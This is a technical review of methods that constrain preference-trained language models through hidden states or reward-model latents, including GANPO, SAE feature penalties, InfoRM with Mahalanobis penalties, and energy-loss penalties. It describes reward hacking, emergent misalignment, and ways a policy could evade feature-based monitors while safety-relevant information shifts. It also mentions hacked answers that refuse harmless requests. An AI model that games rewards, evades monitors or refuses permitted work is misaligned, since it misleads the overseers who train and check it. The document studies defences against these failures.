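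A fixed set of features may be a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods and compared their activations before and after. In the Llama and Qwen models, DPO rotated features that the original and trained models shared, so the same concept pointed in a different direction, and chosen answers became harder to separate from rejected ones. PPO and SimPO left this structure largely intact. Yet DPO hardly changed the models' MT-Bench scores, which went from 6.33 to 6.45 for Llama and from 7.35 to 7.39 for Qwen. An SAE trained on the original model could therefore show a large loss of activity after such a rotation, even if the model behaved almost the same.

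### Can the features be trusted?

FPO's penalty depends on which features the SAE finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) showed that larger SAEs contain features that smaller ones miss, and that many features can be broken down further. Two SAEs of different sizes could therefore give different penalties for the same change in the model.

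*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The SAEs still explained 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction did not mean that they had found the right features. One of the three designs, JumpReLU, is used in Gemma Scope, the public collection that FPO's SAEs came from. If real SAEs miss rare features in the same way, a feature penalty could fail to penalise an unusual behaviour that a policy has learned to exploit.

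The same researchers also trained SAEs on real activations but kept some of the SAEs' parameters at or near random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on changing a model's output by editing its features (0.73 against 0.72). Standard tests therefore cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

In a 2025 study of a Gemma model, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that SAE features were worse than full activations for detecting harmful requests. A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the whole activation vector, was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of attack. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit its training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar attacks. Fine-tuning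 the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Linear probes also did worse when they used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. A penalty on SAE features does not directly limit changes in this discarded information, so a policy could keep its labelled safety features steady while other safety-relevant information shifted.

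Imperfect features can still be useful in training. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) uses them to assign credit to individual tokens when a model solves mathematics or coding problems. It gives more credit to tokens whose features resemble those in correct solutions to the same problem than to tokens whose features resemble those in incorrect ones. This improved average benchmark scores by up to 6.6% in mathematics and 5.6% in coding. The method left the KL penalty unchanged, so these gains come from a better learning signal and are not evidence for a feature-level constraint.

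FPO may not need interpretable features either, at least as a general regulariser. Any set of directions that captures most of the activation vector might restrain the policy equally well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs did as well as SAEs at several other tasks, such as spotting poor-quality data. Yin and colleagues did not compare their SAE with random features or raw activations, so their results do not show that interpretability contributes to the constraint.

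## Can the policy's hidden states be held close to the reference model's?

Training can hold the policy's hidden states close to the reference model's, at least loosely. One method, GANPO, trains a second network to tell the two models' hidden states apart, and trains the policy to make that harder. Its length-controlled win rates were 1.5 to 1.9 points above DPO's on two models. Its developers did not test whether it delays over-optimisation. Simpler penalties on hidden states have had little effect so far.

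Jiang and colleagues introduced GANPO in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (January 2026). GANPO works on whole hidden states, the activation vectors at the model's last layer, whereas FPO compares selected SAE features.

### A classifier in place of a density

The policy and the reference model assign probabilities to tokens but not to hidden states. Researchers can therefore sample hidden states from each model but cannot compute the KL divergence between the two distributions.

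Generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method from 2014 best known for generating images, compare distributions using samples alone. A generator produces data, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an example is real. The discriminator learns to maximise

E_real[log D(h)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(h))],

while the generator learns to minimise it. In GANPO, the reference model's hidden states are the real data and the policy is the generator.

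The best possible discriminator has D(h) = p_ref(h) / [p_ref(h) + p_policy(h)], so its odds, D/(1 − D), are the ratio of the two densities. If there were only two kinds of hidden state, A and B, and the reference model produced each half the time while the policy produced A 80% of the time, this discriminator would assign A a 38% probability of coming from the reference model and B a 71% probability. The odds would be 0.625 (0.50/0.80) for A and 2.5 (0.50/0.20) for B. The objective would equal −1.285. Adding log 4 gives 0.101, which is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. If the two distributions were equal, the discriminator could do no better than chance and this sum would be zero.

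GANPO uses a variant called the relativistic average GAN, which judges each hidden state against the other group's average. Let C(h) be the discriminator's raw score, and let m_ref and m_policy be the average scores of the two groups. The divergence is the largest value that any function C can give to

E_ref[log σ(C(h) − m_policy)] + E_policy[log σ(m_ref − C(h))] + log 4.

In *On Relativistic f-Divergences*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2019) proved that this is a true divergence, meaning it is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are equal. Training has to estimate the averages from small batches, which biases the result. She found that this bias is small and that removing it does not help the generator.

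The proof assumes a perfect discriminator, which she says is unobtainable in practice. A perfect one would not be useful for GANPO anyway. After the first update, the policy maps almost every text to slightly different vectors than the reference model does, so the two sets of vectors hardly overlap. A perfect discriminator could separate them completely, and the divergence would jump to its maximum, log 4, and stay there however far the policy moved. The penalty can grow gradually only because the real discriminator misses small differences, so what the penalty measures depends as much on the discriminator's design as on the theorem.

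### Two discriminators and four sets of hidden states

In each training step, the policy and the reference model both process the chosen and the rejected answer. This gives four sets of hidden states: ref⁺ and pol⁺ for the chosen answer, ref⁻ and pol⁻ for the rejected one. Write ℓ(a ≻ b) for the loss that teaches a discriminator to score group a above group b:

ℓ(a ≻ b) = −E_a[log σ(C(a) − m_b)] − E_b[log σ(m_a − C(b))].

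GANPO has one discriminator for chosen answers and one for rejected answers, and each learns from two comparisons:

| Discriminator | Against the reference model | Against the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers | ref⁺ ≻ pol⁺ | pol⁺ ≻ ref⁻ |
| Rejected answers | ref⁻ ≻ pol⁻ | pol⁻ ≻ ref⁺ |

The policy's adversarial loss, L_adv, reverses the comparisons against the reference model, so it falls when the policy's hidden states score higher than the reference model's. One training step goes as follows:

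1. Draw a batch of preference pairs and compute the four sets of hidden states.
2. Score them with the discriminators, and update a running average of the reference model's scores (90% old value, 10% new).
3. Update both discriminators, at half the policy's learning rate.
4. Update the policy to reduce L_DPO + λL_adv, with λ = 1. The SimPO loss can take the place of L_DPO.

Each discriminator is a small transformer, with two layers for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and four for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It compresses each hidden state to 512 numbers, relates the positions to each other, averages across positions and outputs one score. Each discriminator in the Gemma experiments has about 9 million parameters. Some layers use spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can magnify small differences in its input.

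Adversarial training of text generators is usually difficult because gradients cannot pass through the discrete choice of a token. GANPO avoids this problem by computing the policy's hidden states on fixed answers from the dataset, without generating any text. These states vary smoothly with the policy's parameters.

### Is it only a regulariser?

The comparisons against the opposite label bring the preference labels into the discriminators' training. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so a discriminator can learn nothing from comparing pol⁺ with ref⁺, and comparing pol⁺ with ref⁻ is the same as comparing chosen answers with rejected ones. Each discriminator therefore begins as a small preference classifier trained on the same labels as DPO, and its signal to the policy may contain extra information about which answers are good.

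The reward margins fit this reading. Jiang and colleagues report that GANPO reached larger margins between chosen and rejected answers than DPO or SimPO on both models, which they take as a sign of better preference learning. But in DPO, a larger margin at the same β means that the policy's relative probabilities moved further from the reference model's, and a tighter constraint would normally keep them closer. An experiment without the comparisons against the opposite label could separate the two explanations, but the published ablation varies only the type of discriminator.

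The adversarial loss also has no fixed target. If the reference model's chosen answers score 1.0 on average and one of the policy's answers scores 0.2, that answer contributes 1.17 to the policy's loss. Raising its score to the reference model's average lowers this to 0.69, but raising it to 2.0 lowers it further, to 0.31. Only the discriminator's next updates can remove the incentive to exceed the average.

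### What the penalty leaves free

Like DPO, GANPO does not directly penalise the policy for moving probability to answers outside the dataset. Holding the hidden states steady on the dataset's answers may also restrain the policy on other answers, but the objective does not guarantee this and the paper does not measure it.

The discriminator also compares groups of hidden states without pairing each policy vector with its reference vector. If the policy swapped its representations of two equally common answers, the groups would look the same as before, even though the model's behaviour on both answers could be quite different. A penalty on the distance between matching vectors would detect the swap.

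The contrast between latent space and token space is weaker at the last layer than the paper's argument suggests. If the policy's last-layer hidden states matched the reference model's exactly, and the matrix that turns them into logits stayed the same, the next-token distributions would match too. GANPO differs in how it measures a partial mismatch, using a learned summary of the whole answer instead of a sum over positions.

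### Why the target is the reference model and not a better one

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for not using a stronger model as the target, although GANs are usually meant to imitate good data. A much stronger teacher's representations would differ superficially from the policy's, so the discriminator could tell them apart by style alone and stop giving useful feedback. Running a teacher throughout training would also take a lot of extra compute, whereas DPO already needs the reference model. Another obstacle is that a teacher with a different architecture has hidden states of a different size and meaning, so the two models' vectors would not be directly comparable.

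However, the policy also inherits the reference model's weaknesses. The paper acknowledges that if the fine-tuned reference model's representations are defective, GANPO may keep the policy from moving far enough to correct them. This drawback is common to methods that use a reference model, but it matters more for GANPO because it treats the reference model's hidden states as representative of well-formed language.

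Imitating a stronger model can work for text. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to imitate GPT-5-Chat without access to its hidden states. They trained a discriminator on the text of the answers to score the teacher's above the student's, and used its score as the student's reward in reinforcement learning. GPT-4o's rating of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7.

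Chi and colleagues' experiments also support the worry that a discriminator can tell student from teacher too easily. As a warm-up before the adversarial stage, they trained the student on the teacher's answers for one epoch and trained the discriminator alongside it. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method scored 50.8. It scored 49.7 without the student's warm-up and 49.0 without the discriminator's warm-up, which is about the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers (49.2). They attribute the drop without the student's warm-up to the large initial gap between student and teacher, which made the two easy to tell apart.

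### A small, consistent gain

Jiang and colleagues trained both models on UltraFeedback for one epoch and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B: DPO | 22.76% | 27.79% | 1,668 |
| Gemma-2-2B: GANPO with DPO | 24.17% | 29.69% | 1,664 |
| Gemma-2-2B: SimPO | 30.66% | 36.03% | 1,740 |
| Gemma-2-2B: GANPO with SimPO | 31.37% | 36.74% | 1,745 |
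| Llama-3-8B: DPO | 33.90% | 32.34% | 2,041 |
| Llama-3-8B: GANPO with DPO | 35.23% | 33.87% | 2,043 |
| Llama-3-8B: SimPO | 44.09% | 48.31% | 1,836 |
| Llama-3-8B: GANPO with SimPO | 46.11% | 50.48% | 1,834 |

The length-controlled gain over DPO on Gemma is 1.90 points in the paper's table. The text gives it as 1.41 points, but that is the gain in the raw win rate.

GANPO improved the results in all four comparisons without making the answers noticeably longer, but each gain is small. With 805 questions, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so no single comparison is convincing by itself. The agreement between all four is better evidence, although they share the same questions and judge. Changing the underlying loss from DPO to SimPO had a far larger effect, raising Llama's length-controlled win rate by 16 points. The DPO baseline used β = 0.1, so it may be too weak,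 as in the FPO experiments.

On four other benchmarks, the Gemma model trained with GANPO stayed within 0.4 points of the DPO model:

| | Before preference training | DPO | GANPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 46.32 | 48.37 | 48.67 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 56.73 | 57.02 | 56.93 |
| Reasoning (ANLI) | 47.75 | 47.92 | 48.25 |
| Factuality (TruthfulQA) | 53.11 | 55.28 | 55.67 |

These differences are too small to show an improvement, but they do suggest that the adversarial term does no harm.

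How much training time GANPO adds depends on the loss. Adding it to DPO lengthened training by 4% on Gemma and 5% on Llama. Adding it to SimPO lengthened training by 50% on Gemma and 34% on Llama, partly because SimPO otherwise needs no reference model.

The ablation on Gemma is more informative than the main result. Jiang and colleagues replaced the transformer discriminator with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network, and with a fixed critic based on squared error, which does not learn:

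| Discriminator | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 22.76% | 27.79% |
| Fixed squared error | 22.96% | 27.03% |
| MLP | 22.66% | 27.52% |
| Transformer | 24.17% | 29.69% |

Neither simpler version beat DPO on the length-controlled measure, so moving the constraint into latent space was not enough to improve the answers. The benefit, if it is real, comes from the transformer. The paper attributes this to the transformer's ability to relate distant parts of an answer, but the same pattern would appear if the transformer were simply better at classifying preferences. All the experiments used λ = 1, which may have suited the transformer better than it suited the squared-error critic.

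### High temperatures

Jiang and colleagues also tested how the Gemma models performed with more random sampling. The temperature T divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities. At T = 0 the model always picks the most probable token, at T = 1 it samples from its ordinary distribution, and higher values make unlikely tokens more probable.

Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored answers sampled at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. GANPO scored higher than DPO over a wide range of temperatures, and its lead in win rate grew from T = 1 upwards. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions about format, DPO's accuracy dropped by nearly 20% between T = 0 and T = 1, while GANPO's fell less.

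The paper interprets this as evidence of a more robust internal structure, but a more confident policy would show the same effect. With one suitable and one unsuitable token, raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 1.5 increases the unsuitable token's probability from 10% to 19%, or from 1% to only 4.5%. Measuring the entropy of each policy's next-token distributions would show whether GANPO just made them sharper. High temperature also adds random errors to the output of a finished policy, so these tests do not measure over-optimisation during training.

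### Does the discriminator resist reward hacking?

To study reward hacking, Jiang and colleagues compared the discriminator with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model that they trained on UltraFeedback. They sampled answers at high temperatures and measured how well each model's scores correlated with those of Skywork-Reward-V2, which served as the oracle.

| Sampling temperature | Discriminator | Learned reward model |
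|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 2.0 | 0.52 | −0.50 |

The reward model's result is better described as a failure on out-of-distribution text than as severe reward hacking, which is their term for it. Reward hacking requires something to optimise the score, but these answers were sampled at random and neither scorer influenced them. At such temperatures much of the text is likely to be incoherent, so the test may mostly measure whether a scorer can detect nonsense. A discriminator trained on the hidden states of well-formed answers could do this well and still miss a fluent answer that is padded or flatters the user. The oracle is also a learned model, and it too is scoring text far from normal answers.

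The result is even weaker evidence about policies trained with GANPO. During that training, the discriminators score only answers from the dataset, so their accuracy on noisy text never affects the policy. The paper does not compare DPO and GANPO across KL budgets. It also does not use the discriminator and the reward model to pick the best of n answers, which would take less compute and would test both scorers under optimisation pressure.

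The distillation experiments come closer to a real test. Chi and colleagues' method keeps training the discriminator alongside the student, and they compared it with a version that trained the discriminator first and then froze it. With the frozen discriminator, the student began to hack the reward after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while training with the original method stayed stable for thousands of steps. This supports the idea that a scorer is harder to exploit when it adapts to the policy, as with the retrained reward models described earlier. However, their discriminator saw fresh answers from the student at every step, which GANPO's never does.

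Adapting the discriminator is not a complete solution either. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds on this method, examines which of the student's answers the discriminator should learn from, and adds persistent comparisons to stabilise the learned reward. Cheng, Yang and colleagues had earlier proposed a game between a language model and its reward model in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, as a way to keep up with the policy's changing answers without collecting more human labels.

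### Plain distance and chosen directions

A penalty on hidden states doesn't need a discriminator. LDIFS, a method against forgetting during fine-tuning, adds the squared distance between the two models' hidden states to the loss. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared LDIFS and a KL penalty as defences against emergent misalignment. This is a side effect in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes a model harmful on unrelated questions. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs.

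LDIFS compared hidden states at every fifth layer and every token. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers to general questions after training on four harmful datasets:

| Training data | No penalty | KL penalty | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 26.8% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 20.2% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 24.4% |

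The KL penalty removed about nine-tenths of the misalignment, while LDIFS removed almost none. But the KL penalty also prevented the model from learning arithmetic in which the researchers had swapped the symbols' meanings. The model got 0 to 1% correct under the KL penalty and 29 to 38% under LDIFS, the same as with no penalty. The KL penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language rare in training data.

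LDIFS may have been too weak. Kaczér and colleagues raised its coefficient a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, but this did not much change either the misalignment or how well the model learned the training task. Over the same range, the KL penalty went from having a mild effect to nearly preventing the model from learning the task. A fair comparison would need to test LDIFS at coefficients large enough to affect the results. The same doubt applies to the squared-error result in the GANPO ablation.

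Acting on one chosen direction had much more effect. The same researchers tested persona vectors, which represent a trait such as "evil" as the average difference between hidden states under two system prompts. They added the vector during training, so that training would push the model less towards the trait, and removed it afterwards. This cut emergent misalignment by 97% on average. But in a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, training with a strong vector lowered accuracy from 66% to 38%, whereas ordinary training raised it to 91%.

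*BLOCK-EM* (2026) finds a small set of internal features that cause emergent misalignment and uses an actual penalty to hold them close to their values in the frozen original model during fine-tuning. This suppressed the misalignment while the model still learned its task. With longer training, however, the misalignment could return, and causal tests suggested that it then bypassed the blocked features. This supports the earlier concern about FPO that behaviour can change while the monitored features stay steady.

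A targeted constraint can work without reading hidden states. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied student models that pick up a teacher's hidden bias from harmless-looking number sequences. They use the log probabilities that the student gives to a fixed set of test answers to estimate how far it has drifted towards the trait. The penalty is zero within an allowed range and grows with the square of any excess. This penalty cut the rate of malicious answers from 29.6% to 6.5% with little loss of accuracy on the main task. Like *BLOCK-EM*, the method requires developers to know in advance which trait they want to block, whereas a general regulariser has to work against unforeseen errors.

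### Was GANPO the first?

FPO penalised changes in features computed from hidden states before GANPO was introduced, so the GANPO paper's claim to present the first latent-space regulariser for preference optimisation is too broad. GANPO's new contribution is to compare whole hidden states, using discriminators that learn during training. No independent replication of GANPO appears to have been published.

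Other researchers had also used hidden states for preference learning without penalising their drift. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) list several such methods from 2024, including one that learns steering vectors from preference pairs. Their own method freezes the model's weights and trains small controllers that edit hidden states as the model generates text. With 256 to 16,384 trained parameters, it was competitive with DPO on three tasks, although the researchers did not equalise training data or computation between the methods. Developers can switch the controllers off and recover the original model exactly, which no penalty during training allows.

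## Can reward hacking be caught in a reward model's representations?

Researchers can catch some kinds of reward hacking in a reward model's representations, at least when the model is specially trained. In one group's experiments, answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay far from ordinary answers in the model's latent space. A penalty on this distance beat a KL penalty by a wide margin on ordinary requests and by a narrow one on harmful requests. The experiments did not test whether a policy could learn hacks that lie close to ordinary answers in that space.

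These methods are used in reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, not in DPO. They are a more direct test than the GANPO experiments of whether latent constraints limit reward hacking, because their penalties apply to the policy's own answers.

### A reward model with a bottleneck

An ordinary reward model can use any feature that helps it predict the preference labels, including accidental ones such as length. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to limit this with a reward model called InfoRM, which the group had introduced in *InfoRM* (2024). InfoRM compresses the prompt and answer into a short vector s of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the reward from s alone. The aim is to

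maximise I(s; preference) − λ · I(text; s | preference).

I(A; B) is mutual information, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. In this design, called an information bottleneck, the first term favours information that predicts the preference, and the second penalises any other information about the text. The coefficient λ (β in the paper) sets the balance between the two terms.

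Neither term is practical to compute directly, so training uses bounds on them. For each number in s, the model outputs a mean m and a spread v, then draws the number from a normal distribution. A small network g turns s into a reward. The loss for a preference pair is

−log σ(g(s_w) − g(s_l)) + λ [KL(p(s | y_w) ‖ N) + KL(p(s | y_l) ‖ N)],

where N is a standard normal distribution. The first part is the usual reward-model loss. The second has nothing to do with the policy's distance from the reference model. It measures how far s departs from pure noise, which would contain no information about the text. Each number in s contributes ½(m² + v² − 1 − log v²). This is zero for m = 0 and v = 1, and 2.3 for m = 2 and v = 0.5. At λ = 0.1, the second case adds 0.23 to the loss, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the predictions by more than that.

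The bottleneck cannot separate accidental cues from real ones if both predict the labels. If raters strongly favoured long answers, length would survive the compression. Weak cues are easier to remove, and length is a weak cue in Anthropic's dialogue data, where the chosen answers are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Llama-2-7B policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model.

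InfoRM ranked answers more accurately than an ordinary reward model on four benchmarks unlike its training data, with gains of 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. On held-out pairs from the training datasets, the two were about equally accurate in most cases.

Better evidence comes from the *InfoRM* paper, which used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. With an ordinary proxy reward model, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising, whereas both kept rising with InfoRM, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary proxy helped up to a coefficient of 0.001, but larger values lowered the final gold reward. InfoRM without a penalty reached a higher final gold reward than the ordinary proxy did at any KL setting tested. These results support the InfoRM reward model, but they don't test the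 latent penalty that the group later built on it.

### Measuring how unusual an answer is

Miao and colleagues then looked at where hacked answers fall in InfoRM's latent space. They trained policies with an ordinary reward model until hacking appeared, and asked GPT-4 to flag answers that repeated themselves, refused harmless requests or strayed from the question. For example, when asked what soil suits a cactus, one policy answered, wished the user luck and then explained how to move a succulent outdoors.

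They passed these answers and answers from the fine-tuned starting model through InfoRM. The starting model's answers formed a cluster. Most of the trained policy's answers stayed close to it, but the hacked ones lay well outside. The pattern appeared with four language models on 15 datasets.

To put a number on this, they used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the starting model's answers normally vary:

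D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)],

where μ is the average vector of those answers and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.

Suppose s had only two numbers, one for length and one for information content, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Longer answers usually contain more information, so let their correlation be 0.9. For a point (a, b), the formula becomes D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19.

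| | Length | Information | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and informative | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Long and empty | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.1 | 6.7 |

Both answers are the same straight-line distance from the average, but only the second combines length and information in a way that is rare for the starting model. The real latent dimensions have no such labels, but on Llama-2-7B the Mahalanobis distance still separated hacked answers from normal ones, while straight-line distance and cosine distance (based on the angle between vectors) did not.

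### From distance to penalty

The regulariser, called IBL (information bottleneck latent regularisation), subtracts this distance from the reward:

maximise E[r(x, y) − γ · D(s)].

At γ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.67 for the long and empty answer in the example and 0.15 for the long and informative one. Rewording an answer doesn't change the penalty if s stays the same, however improbable the new tokens are under the reference model. The penalty needs no reference model during training, because the reward model already computes s and developers can calculate μ and Σ in advance.

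IBL measures how far each answer is from a central point in latent space. Miao and colleagues describe it as a constraint on distributions, but it does not compare the policy's distribution with the reference model's. With 128 latent dimensions, the reference model's own answers typically lie about √128, or 11.3, from the central point. A policy that gave the same central answer every time would therefore incur a smaller penalty than the reference model itself, whereas a KL penalty would discourage such a collapse. The researchers argue that IBL leaves more room for exploration, but their evidence is higher win rates rather than a measure of how varied the answers are.

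They also present IBL as equivalent to pessimism, the worst-case principle behind χPO. Their proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the latent numbers. The preference data fix the weights only approximately, and the uncertainty is greatest in directions where the answers in the data hardly differ. With h for the latent vector, the lowest plausible reward is then

estimated reward − √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h),

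where B sets how much uncertainty to allow for. The second term becomes IBL when γ replaces √B and distances start from μ instead of zero.

The equivalence is only approximate. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, but InfoRM computes it with a small neural network. The proof also assumes that the fine-tuned starting model wrote the answers in the preference data, but the experiments used Anthropic's existing datasets. Finally, the proof takes the worst case separately for each answer, which is more cautious than taking it for the policy's average reward. It therefore gives a plausible reason to penalise unusual answers, but no guarantee for the system tested.

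### Did it beat KL?

Miao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on conversations, trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and ran PPO on equal numbers of prompts from the two sets. The harmlessness prompts include many requests that a model should refuse or handle with care. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders.

On Llama-2-7B, with InfoRM as the reward model in both cases, IBL beat the KL penalty in 57.0% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, tied in 30.0% and lost 13.0%. On harmlessness prompts, it won 30.0%, tied 45.8% and lost 24.2%. The other models show the same contrast. The table gives IBL's wins minus its losses, in percentage points, against InfoRM with a KL penalty and against InfoRM with no penalty:

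| | Against KL: helpfulness | Against KL: harmlessness | Against no penalty: helpfulness | Against no penalty: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.0 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.6 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 25.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 6.1 | 12.1 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 15.2 |

On helpfulness prompts, IBL was far better than KL but only slightly better than no penalty, so its lead over KL probably comes mostly from the KL penalty hurting performance, not from IBL preventing hacking. On harmlessness prompts, where performance with InfoRM alone still declined late in training, both penalties seem to have helped, and IBL was only a little better than KL.

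The result therefore depends heavily on the KL coefficient, which Miao and colleagues chose by hand for the best results from eight values between 0.0001 and 1. A very small coefficient should have left the policy close to the one trained without a penalty, which nearly matched IBL on helpfulness prompts. The chosen value may have been large enough to limit hacking on harmlessness prompts but too large for helpfulness prompts. IBL would then have a real advantage, because one setting suits both kinds of prompt. The paper doesn't report results for each coefficient on each kind of prompt or a comparison at equal KL divergence, either of which would test this.

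InfoRM without a penalty did not always beat the standard approach of an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts, the standard approach won 37.8% of comparisons for Qwen2.5-7B and lost 29.7%, with the rest tied. It was also slightly ahead for Llama-3-8B.

IBL helped less when there was less hacking to prevent. Training on twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts lowered the risk of hacking, and IBL's lead over InfoRM alone on harmlessness prompts was then 9 points, compared with 15 to 26 in the main experiments. This fits the claim that IBL works by limiting hacking, although the change in the training mix could have had other effects.

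### An alarm during training

The same distance can serve as a warning signal. If the starting model's vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary answer lies at least as far out as a given answer. In the two-number example, this probability is 31% for the long and informative answer and about 2 in 10 billion for the long and empty one. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's answers for which this probability falls below a threshold such as 1%.

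Miao and colleagues first transform the vectors to make hacked answers stand out more. They also drop extreme answers from the starting model's sample to bring it closer to a normal distribution. The 1% threshold is therefore only nominal, and a rise in MOP is more informative than its exact level.

With an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as outliers appeared. The researchers used it to choose settings for InfoRM and IBL and to decide when to stop training. On Llama-2-7B, PPO with an ordinary reward model and MOP-guided early stopping beat PPO with a KL penalty on both test sets, AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's helpfulness data. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty works much like early stopping, so a good stopping signal could replace part of what the penalty does. Unlike DPO's loss and ranking accuracy, MOP depends on the policy's current outputs,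 and it needs no judge once InfoRM is trained.

However, MOP is not a fair test of IBL. IBL penalises the distance that MOP measures, so a low MOP under IBL shows that the penalty reduced that distance, whether or not the answers are better. The win rates are more independent evidence.

### Energy loss in the policy's last layer

The same group had earlier tried a simpler measurement inside the policy instead of the reward model. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. A layer's energy loss is the energy of its input minus the energy of its output, averaged over the tokens of the answer. If a layer turns (3, −2, 1) into (2, −1, 0.5), the energy falls from 6 to 3.5, a loss of 2.5.

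Energy loss in the last layer rose gradually during PPO, mainly because the layer's output shrank. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had a higher energy loss than other answers from the same policy. Earlier layers showed less consistent patterns. The method, called EPPO, therefore penalises the change in the last layer:

r(x, y) − η · |energy loss of the starting model − energy loss of the policy|.

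Developers compute the starting model's value for each prompt once and store it. The constraint is very loose because it reduces each answer to one number, and many different hidden states have the same energy.

The researchers' theorem does not explain why a general rise in energy loss during training should make answers less relevant, although they offer it as an explanation. It puts an upper limit on the mutual information between prompt and answer, their measure of relevance. But the formula subtracts the average energy loss from each answer's value before squaring, so the limit depends only on how much energy loss varies between prompts and would not change if energy loss rose equally everywhere. The researchers also observed that answers with excessive energy loss depended less on the prompt, which is better support for the method.

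EPPO's comparison with KL is more thorough than IBL's. The table shows how often EPPO beat PPO with each of five KL coefficients on Llama-3-8B, as judged by GPT-4. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| KL coefficient | Dialogue: wins | Dialogue: losses | Summaries: wins | Summaries: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 65% | 16% | 64% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 56% | 17% | 63% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 20% | 61% | 16% |
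| 0.1 | 58% | 18% | 57% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 17% | 63% | 14% |

The best KL coefficient lies inside the tested range on both tasks, and EPPO still leads by 31 points on dialogue and 39 on summaries, so poor tuning of KL is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Two human annotators also preferred EPPO, by 49% to 19% on dialogue and 51% to 20% on summaries. The advantage was smaller on some models. With Mistral-7B, for example, EPPO beat KL by only 36% to 34% on harmlessness prompts.

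On Llama-3-8B, EPPO with an ordinary reward model also beat InfoRM trained with plain PPO, by 40% to 21% on helpfulness prompts and 48% to 20% on harmlessness prompts. The later IBL experiments did not include EPPO, so it is unclear whether IBL's more elaborate latent penalty improves on EPPO's, which uses a single number.

### What counts as hacking?

The outlier pattern depends on the bottleneck. When Miao and colleagues repeated the analysis in an ordinary reward model's latent space, the answers were more scattered and the outliers were not reliably cases of reward hacking. Developers would therefore have to train a new reward model with the bottleneck before using IBL or MOP.

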